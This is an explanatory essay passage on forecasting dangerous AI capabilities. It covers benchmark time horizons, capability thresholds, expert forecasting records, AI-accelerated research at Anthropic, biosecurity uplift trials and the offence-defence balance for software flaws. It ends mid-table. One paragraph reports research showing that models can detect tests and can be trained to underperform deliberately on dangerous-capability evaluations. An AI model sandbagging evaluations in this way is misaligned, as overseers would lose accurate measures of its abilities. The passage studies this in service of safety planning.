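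Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring and mostly disappear when testers give partial credit. This helps forecasters, who can watch partial scores rise before a model can complete the task. It doesn't fully solve their problem, because real attacks are often all-or-nothing too. A program that almost breaks into a network has still failed, and partial scores alone don't show when it will stop making the last errors.

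Forecasters can partly get round this by using a general index of ability instead of compute. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam reports a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in ECI went with a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours applied a similar conversion to Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate avoids the shortage of long tasks only by assuming that the earlier relationship between index score and time horizon still holds.

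Compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. Developers find better training methods, which produce more ability from the same compute, and they let models reason for longer before answering. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR, which examined a recent speed-up at Anthropic, as "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed it.

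### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, what steps they would take and what stops them at present. Suppose testers fear that a novice could use an AI model to make a dangerous virus, and that novices usually fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong. Testers would do better to write troubleshooting problems taken from real laboratory work, or to give harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of novices and let only one group use the model, than to test the model on textbook facts. A textbook test would reveal little, since novices can already read textbooks.

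Another threat model is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each AI model helps build a better successor. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that RSI is dangerous because each round leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping with the next one.

METR (2026) assessed this threat before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by asking whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at the company and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. The testers had ten business days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR said the evaluation was not meant to check compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

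A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, set in advance, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Ideally, it is the point where the model can help an attacker past whatever was stopping them. In the virus example, a developer might choose the score of a trained virologist, reasoning that a novice with such help would no longer get stuck. This choice depends heavily on the threat model. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, even a very high score on written problems would be little evidence of danger.

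Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research by an outcome. According to Rodriguez, the threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. This threshold is close to the harm that people fear, but no single test can show whether a model has reached it, so the company has to combine benchmark trends with surveys of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up at an earlier stage.

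Developers set the test threshold that triggers action somewhat below the capability level they consider dangerous, because a model may pass that level between tests and users may get more out of it than testers did. For example, Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023 and since replaced, called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods. It also called for tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that grew fourfold just after a test would still have a 1.5-fold buffer left.

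In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompting, access to tools, and software that lets the model plan and check its work. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. They usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A model can therefore reach a dangerous level of capability months after its release without any change to the model itself, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw it. Testers try to anticipate this by using the best techniques they know, but they can't test the model with techniques that haven't been invented yet.

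Test scores will also be too low if a model recognises the test and holds back. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could be instructed or trained to do badly on dangerous-capability questions while keeping their scores on ordinary ones. Neither result shows that models hide dangerous abilities on their own initiative. But if scores level off, a forecaster can't tell from the scores alone whether ability has stopped growing or models are increasingly underperforming. More realistic tests can help, as can briefly training the model on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to keep hiding its ability.

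### Asking for conditional forecasts

Tests measure only models that already exist, so researchers ask people with relevant knowledge to forecast what will come later and how much harm would follow. These forecasts can be conditional, meaning they give the probability of one event assuming another has happened.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of top virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also screened orders for synthetic DNA and protected their AI models better.

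Splitting the question this way separates disagreement about when a capability will arrive from disagreement about how much it matters. If someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of having the capability next year, the overall risk for that year is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.8 per cent. If they later revise the 40 per cent, they can keep the other estimates. The estimate that the two safeguards would remove most of the added risk doesn't depend on the date, so it may be the most useful of these estimates to a government.

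Experts are not an independent source on dates, because they see the same charts as everyone else and revise their estimates accordingly. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described one such revision at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given an even chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After a single new report from METR, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Judging the accuracy of such forecasts would require a longer record.

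### From an arrival date to a lead time

The arrival date of a dangerous capability matters mainly relative to how long safeguards take to build. Lead time is the time between a credible warning and the capability's arrival, and a safeguard that takes longer than that to build will be late.

Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and a developer has set its threshold at one month of skilled work, or 167 hours. The horizon has to double log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, times to reach the threshold. That takes 13.5 months if it doubles every four months, and 23.7 months if it doubles every seven. A safeguard that takes 18 months would be ready 4.5 months after the horizon reaches the threshold in the first case, and 5.7 months before in the second. It would be ready just in time if the doubling time were about 5.3 months.

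The starting point matters as much as the pace. The ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 and 66 hours, give very different answers:

| Horizon now | Doublings needed | Arrival at 4 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 20.2 months | 35.4 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 23.7 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5.4 months | 9.4 months |

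The safeguard is late at either pace if the horizon is 66 hours, and in time at either pace if it is 5 hours, though only just at the faster one. A planner could therefore learn more from better measurement of today's models than from further argument about the doubling time. The calculation also assumes that the danger begins at a month-long horizon on software tasks, which no curve can establish.

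### When the trend itself changes

All of these estimates assume that the future pace will resemble some past pace. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them. Two straight lines fitted the data on those three best, one for ordinary models and one for models trained to reason at length, and the second rose two to three times as fast. A forecaster who had fitted a line before reasoning models appeared would have predicted too slow a pace.

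More worryingly, AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's central estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

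METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. This is the less secure part of the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

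Some of the public evidence is weak. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the measured doubling of progress. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the whole project may not speed up as much as each person's work, since experiments still have to wait for computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, although they cover the kinds of task that are easiest to measure.

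By contrast, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

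Both reports can be right, since companies may adopt AI in their research at different speeds and each report used its own index. Anthropic's index may also have risen faster partly because the company was catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. The speed-up at Anthropic seems real and its cause probable, but it remains unclear whether the whole industry has sped up.

Anthropic's threshold shows how little warning a change of pace can leave. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. METR later judged that the public version of that report understated the acceleration under way. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the illustrative example, doubling the pace of the seven-month trend would bring the dangerous capability forward from 23.7 months away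 to 11.8. The 18-month safeguard would then be more than six months late instead of almost six months early.

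## Are the forecasts reliable enough to act on?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. But in the one large experiment on how much AI helps with practical laboratory work, they expected far more success than the experiment found. Nobody has a track record of forecasting dangers as rare as human extinction, and critics argue that probability estimates for them are too unreliable to guide policy.

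### Forecasts of AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some about the year 2100. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the short-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

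Four of the settled questions were about AI. Three were about written benchmarks in competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

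An event that someone considers 10 per cent likely will sometimes happen, but the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes multiply to about 1 in 32,000. Multiplying them assumes that the outcomes were independent. The same improvements in language models drove all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large miss than as four separate ones.

The same people erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts.

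Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A government that wants to predict when an AI capability will arrive should probably start from the trend line and ask experts mainly for reasons to depart from it.

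People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI analysed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

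| Benchmark | Best score around the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

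The forecasts were almost exact for research problems and mathematics, but 20 points too low for hacking, the most obviously dangerous skill on the list. Judging by the reasons respondents gave, some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might invite scrutiny.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60 per cent chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30 per cent chance to a rise from medium to high for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. These ratings are weaker evidence than test scores because OpenAI decides them. When it first treated a model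 as high-risk in biology, in July 2025, it called the step precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence.

Forecasters were still underestimating test results in 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys regularly, to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

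The median expert also gave an even chance that time horizons would reach eight hours by 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 is about 1.2 doublings, or one every two and a half to three years, whereas time horizons had recently been doubling every four to seven months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, but forecasts of that kind have not had a good record so far.

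Surveys can also mislead through their wording. An early LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The writer titotal pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that LEAP had asked what share of its members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it if it does not. This person should expect a share of 34 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), well above the 20 per cent chance they give rapid progress.

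At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, so it is hard to know what the 23 per cent measures. The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that researchers can eventually score a forecast of the panel's answer, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been. It also said its main findings did not depend on this question, which titotal thought was fair. A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

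### Forecasts of practical danger

A high test score is dangerous only if the ability it measures helps somebody do harm, and forecasters have found that harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert expected the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic to rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test. Most respondents did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

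Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already about five times their baseline. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the people were different and the second definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that a conditional forecast may differ from the forecasts people make once the condition comes true. Perhaps the experts had imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also transform laboratory work, and then saw one pass while laboratories stayed much the same. Planners who rely on such forecasts should ask for new ones when the condition comes true.

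*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on practical help. It describes a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

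Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecasts among 77 forecasters were 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Superforecasters came closest, at 16 and 8 per cent. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 40 and 30 per cent. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though the groups were small.

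The trial shows clearly that forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but much less clearly that they overestimated the difference AI would make. The median forecasts implied that AI would slightly more than double the success rate. The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval included a doubling, as it ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

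AI also seemed to help modestly. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

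Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

Those new forecasts may be too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had been following a plan that could have worked. The success rate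 at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, not 21, although people who found a workable plan may also have been more skilful than the rest.

Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with better models as future work, so nobody yet knows how much the improvement matters in a laboratory.

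There is already strong evidence that AI helps with purely digital tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment on eight sets of biology problems in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Half of the participants in Active Site's trial came from biological fields, and prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped them with cell culture. But the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so it did not measure how much AI helps people with practical skills.

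### Why test scores and practical results diverge

A company can train its models for a particular kind of test and get a score within hours. A practical project depends on several things going right, and AI may improve only some of them. Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 50 to 90 per cent, but the chance of carrying it out stays at 10 per cent, overall success rises only from 5 to 9 per cent. A test of planning would show a large gain, but a trial of the whole project with 77 people in each group would show about three extra successes, which could easily be luck.

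How much a model helps also depends on the user's skill. Experts write most biology tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40 per cent of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, points out that trials may underestimate real-world danger because people get better at using a model in the months after its release.

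Practical effects do not always lag behind forecasts. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The errors seem to depend more on whether the work is digital or physical. Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about software and too optimistic about carbon capture, hydrogen and laboratory work, though this pattern was found afterwards in a handful of studies.

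An older set of forecasts supports the same conclusion. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel judging the list in hindsight found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers and two-way pocket telephones, but they also expected months-long human hibernation and artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

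Albright linked the success of computing forecasts to long, steady improvements in cost and performance. This is encouraging for forecasts of AI, at least while AI's trends last, and less so for biotechnology. However, checking a list of expected inventions can reveal only false alarms, not how many important inventions the list left out, which matters more when one of them could be catastrophic.

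### The objection from speculation

Some critics think better forecasting cannot solve the problem. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person would have to describe a wheel, and so would have invented it.

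Popper's argument is strongest against predictions of discoveries that nobody has thought of yet. It explains why the Soviet censors could not have recognised the stealth bomber in Ufimtsev's equations. It is weaker when people can describe a capability before they know how to achieve it. Forecasters could ask whether AI would win a gold medal in mathematics without knowing what method it would use, and biologists can describe a mirror bacterium that nobody can build. Popper also allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. His argument still applies to predictions of when something will happen, because a new idea can change any trend, as happened when developers taught models to reason at length.

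The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers estimate probabilities by counting similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A probability can also be derived from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory of how advanced AI would behave. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody has shown that they are good at estimating this risk.

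The lack of a base rate is a serious difficulty in forecasting the risks of new technologies. For natural risks, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall could use humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years. They calculated in 2019 that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The record for nuclear weapons is much shorter. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, but even with a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of no such war in that time. Experience alone therefore rules out only very high estimates. Technologies that do not exist yet have no record from which to estimate a risk.

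Waiting for more evidence would do little to show which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent. The probability of thirty years without a catastrophe would be about 74 per cent if the first were right and 99.7 per cent if the second were. After such a period, an observer who started with no preference should favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.35, although the two estimates differ a hundredfold. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) accepts that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

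The results of the 2022 tournament mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use their track records to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had four months and financial incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people search for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term, which fits this explanation.

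### Acting without a precise number

Supporters of the strategy can reply that a planner often needs only to know which danger is larger, or whether a risk exceeds some level. The tournament allows a partial test of the first claim. These were the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, as its organisers reported in 2023:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
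| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters and experts both ranked AI first, although their estimates for it differed eightfold. They disagreed about the order of the other two risks. The ranking also depends on the outcome. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, superforecasters put nuclear weapons (4 per cent) ahead of AI (about 2 per cent), while experts put AI (12 per cent) ahead of nuclear weapons (8 per cent).

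More recent forecasts show that a ranking of risks can depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert attributed about 30 per cent of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if AI progresses slowly, and 67 per cent if it progresses rapidly. A funder could reasonably conclude from these answers that AI deserves a large share of attention, but they vary too much to settle how the rest should be divided. The participants had also read much of the same material, so their agreement on a ranking is not evidence that it is correct.

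For the second claim, a planner can calculate how high the risk must be to justify the cost of a measure. Suppose that an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, and that a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would remove two thirds of the risk. The safeguard pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 0.15 per cent. The medians in the surveys of 77 forecasters, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, are both above that threshold. But a quarter of those forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and at that level the safeguard would prevent only about $33 million of expected damage a year. The planner doesn't need to know the exact risk, but still has to decide whether the lowest estimates are credible.

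This reply therefore works well for measures that require little sacrifice to address moderately likely harms, but badly for extinction. Estimates of extinction risk differ more, and the loss would be so large that almost any probability above zero can seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

### Measures that pay under many forecasts

Because forecasters have made errors in both directions, the record better supports measures that are useful whichever forecast proves right than plans that succeed only if AI helps attackers by a particular date. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, is useful against attackers whether or not they use AI, so it would still be useful if AI began helping them ten years later than expected. The experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey expected such screening, combined with better protection of AI models, to remove most of the risk that AI would add.

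Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this position than their criticism might suggest. They favoured policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they opposed restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify. They disagree with many supporters of the strategy mainly over measures with major drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development, and the forecasting record provides little support for either side on those measures.

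Preparing too early is also less harmful than preparing too late. The senior author, writing for METR, argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. The filters that stop models from assisting with biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, and starting early also gives a company time to reduce the number of legitimate questions they block. If the danger arrives late, the company has spent some money too soon. Large trials are also slow. Active Site's took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

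Supporters also reply that inaction relies on a forecast too, because a government that does nothing about a possible danger is acting as if the danger were small or distant, or as if there would be time to respond later. The no-change rule is a crude version of that assumption. It did well across the tournament's 38 questions, many of which concerned things that rarely happen, but it would have done very badly on the four AI questions, where scores rose further than nearly everyone expected. The record therefore does not support treating waiting as a neutral default for AI, though assuming no change has been reasonable for many other things.

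The reply shows that people who choose to wait must also justify their choice. It cannot show that the benefits of any particular precaution outweigh its drawbacks, though its supporters sometimes want it to. Someone could use the same reasoning to demand action against almost any imaginable danger.

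## Can technologies be sorted into dangerous and protective ones?

A planner who could forecast every new capability would still have to decide which ones to speed up and which to hold back. That is hard because many technologies are dual use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse numbers. The altered virus killed mice, including many that were immune to ordinary mousepox. This pest-control research also suggested how someone might make a human pox virus deadlier.

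### Why people disagree about the labels

Nielsen lists technologies that well-informed people put in opposite categories. One is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which threatens mass killing in order to deter it. Another is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, which would only have destroyed incoming missiles. Many analysts thought it would increase the danger, because a country that no longer feared retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and its rival might do something rash before the shield was ready. A third is brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with advanced AI or give companies and governments a way to control people. In Nielsen's experience, people on both sides of such questions tend to call their own answer obvious.

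Who adopts a technology first also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hospitals, power companies and other critical services need reliable tools, and that no standard way exists to check the quality of AI tools for cyber defence. Attackers can use a tool even if it often fails. The same invention could therefore help attackers for some years before most defenders trust it enough to install it.

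General-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI are even harder to classify. A planner would have to estimate the effect of every use, including those nobody has thought of yet, and add up the effects. If one use could cause a catastrophe, the total depends mostly on the probability of that use, which is likely to be the least certain of the estimates.

### How the balance changes with effort

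The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to defending at a given state of technology. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance can shift when both sides do more of the same thing, although people often talk as if each technology had one fixed balance.

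They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless, because the attacker goes around it, so doubling the length much more than doubles the protection. Searching for software flaws has a similar structure. An attacker wants zero days, which are flaws that the defenders have not found. In the simplest version of the model, both sides search at random and independently, and the expected number of zero days is

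*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

where *N* is the total number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are the numbers that the attacker's and the defender's efforts would uncover. The first term is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days (flaws the attacker has found and the defender hasn't). If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. Better search tools for everyone therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

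Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern is a reasonable starting assumption for many kinds of conflict, but it depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. They doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, since its interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and the ship fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That means 2.5 out of ten or 25 out of a hundred, so the ship fares worse as both sides add weapons at the same rate.

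The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it. Both simplifications matter a good deal in practice.

### What happened when AI began finding flaws

In 2025, AI looked as if it might repair software flaws nearly as well as it could find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent, or about four fifths of those it found.

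The web browser Firefox is the best example so far of AI helping defenders. Its developers fixed 22 security flaws in one release after scanning the code with an Anthropic model, and then 271 in the April 2026 release after using the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that attackers had an advantage when only skilled people could find some flaws, because an attacker could spend months looking for just one. That advantage shrinks if machines can find all of them cheaply.

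That may turn out to be true, but in November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that another company's AI model had found 81 more flaws in Firefox. Some could be in code written since April, and others could be flaws the earlier search missed. In either case, Firefox had not yet reached the point in the theoretical model where the attacker finds nothing new.

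Fixing flaws has also become the slow part of the work, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws its models have found there. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already reported in May that some maintainers were asking the company to slow down. By contrast, companies using a related tool on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

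Adding repair to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model changes its result. Suppose that, of the flaws the defender finds, it fixes only a share *r* before an attacker can use them. If each side finds *x* of the ten flaws, the attacker is left with *x* × (1 − *rx*/10) usable ones.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes 80% | If it fixes 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
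| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
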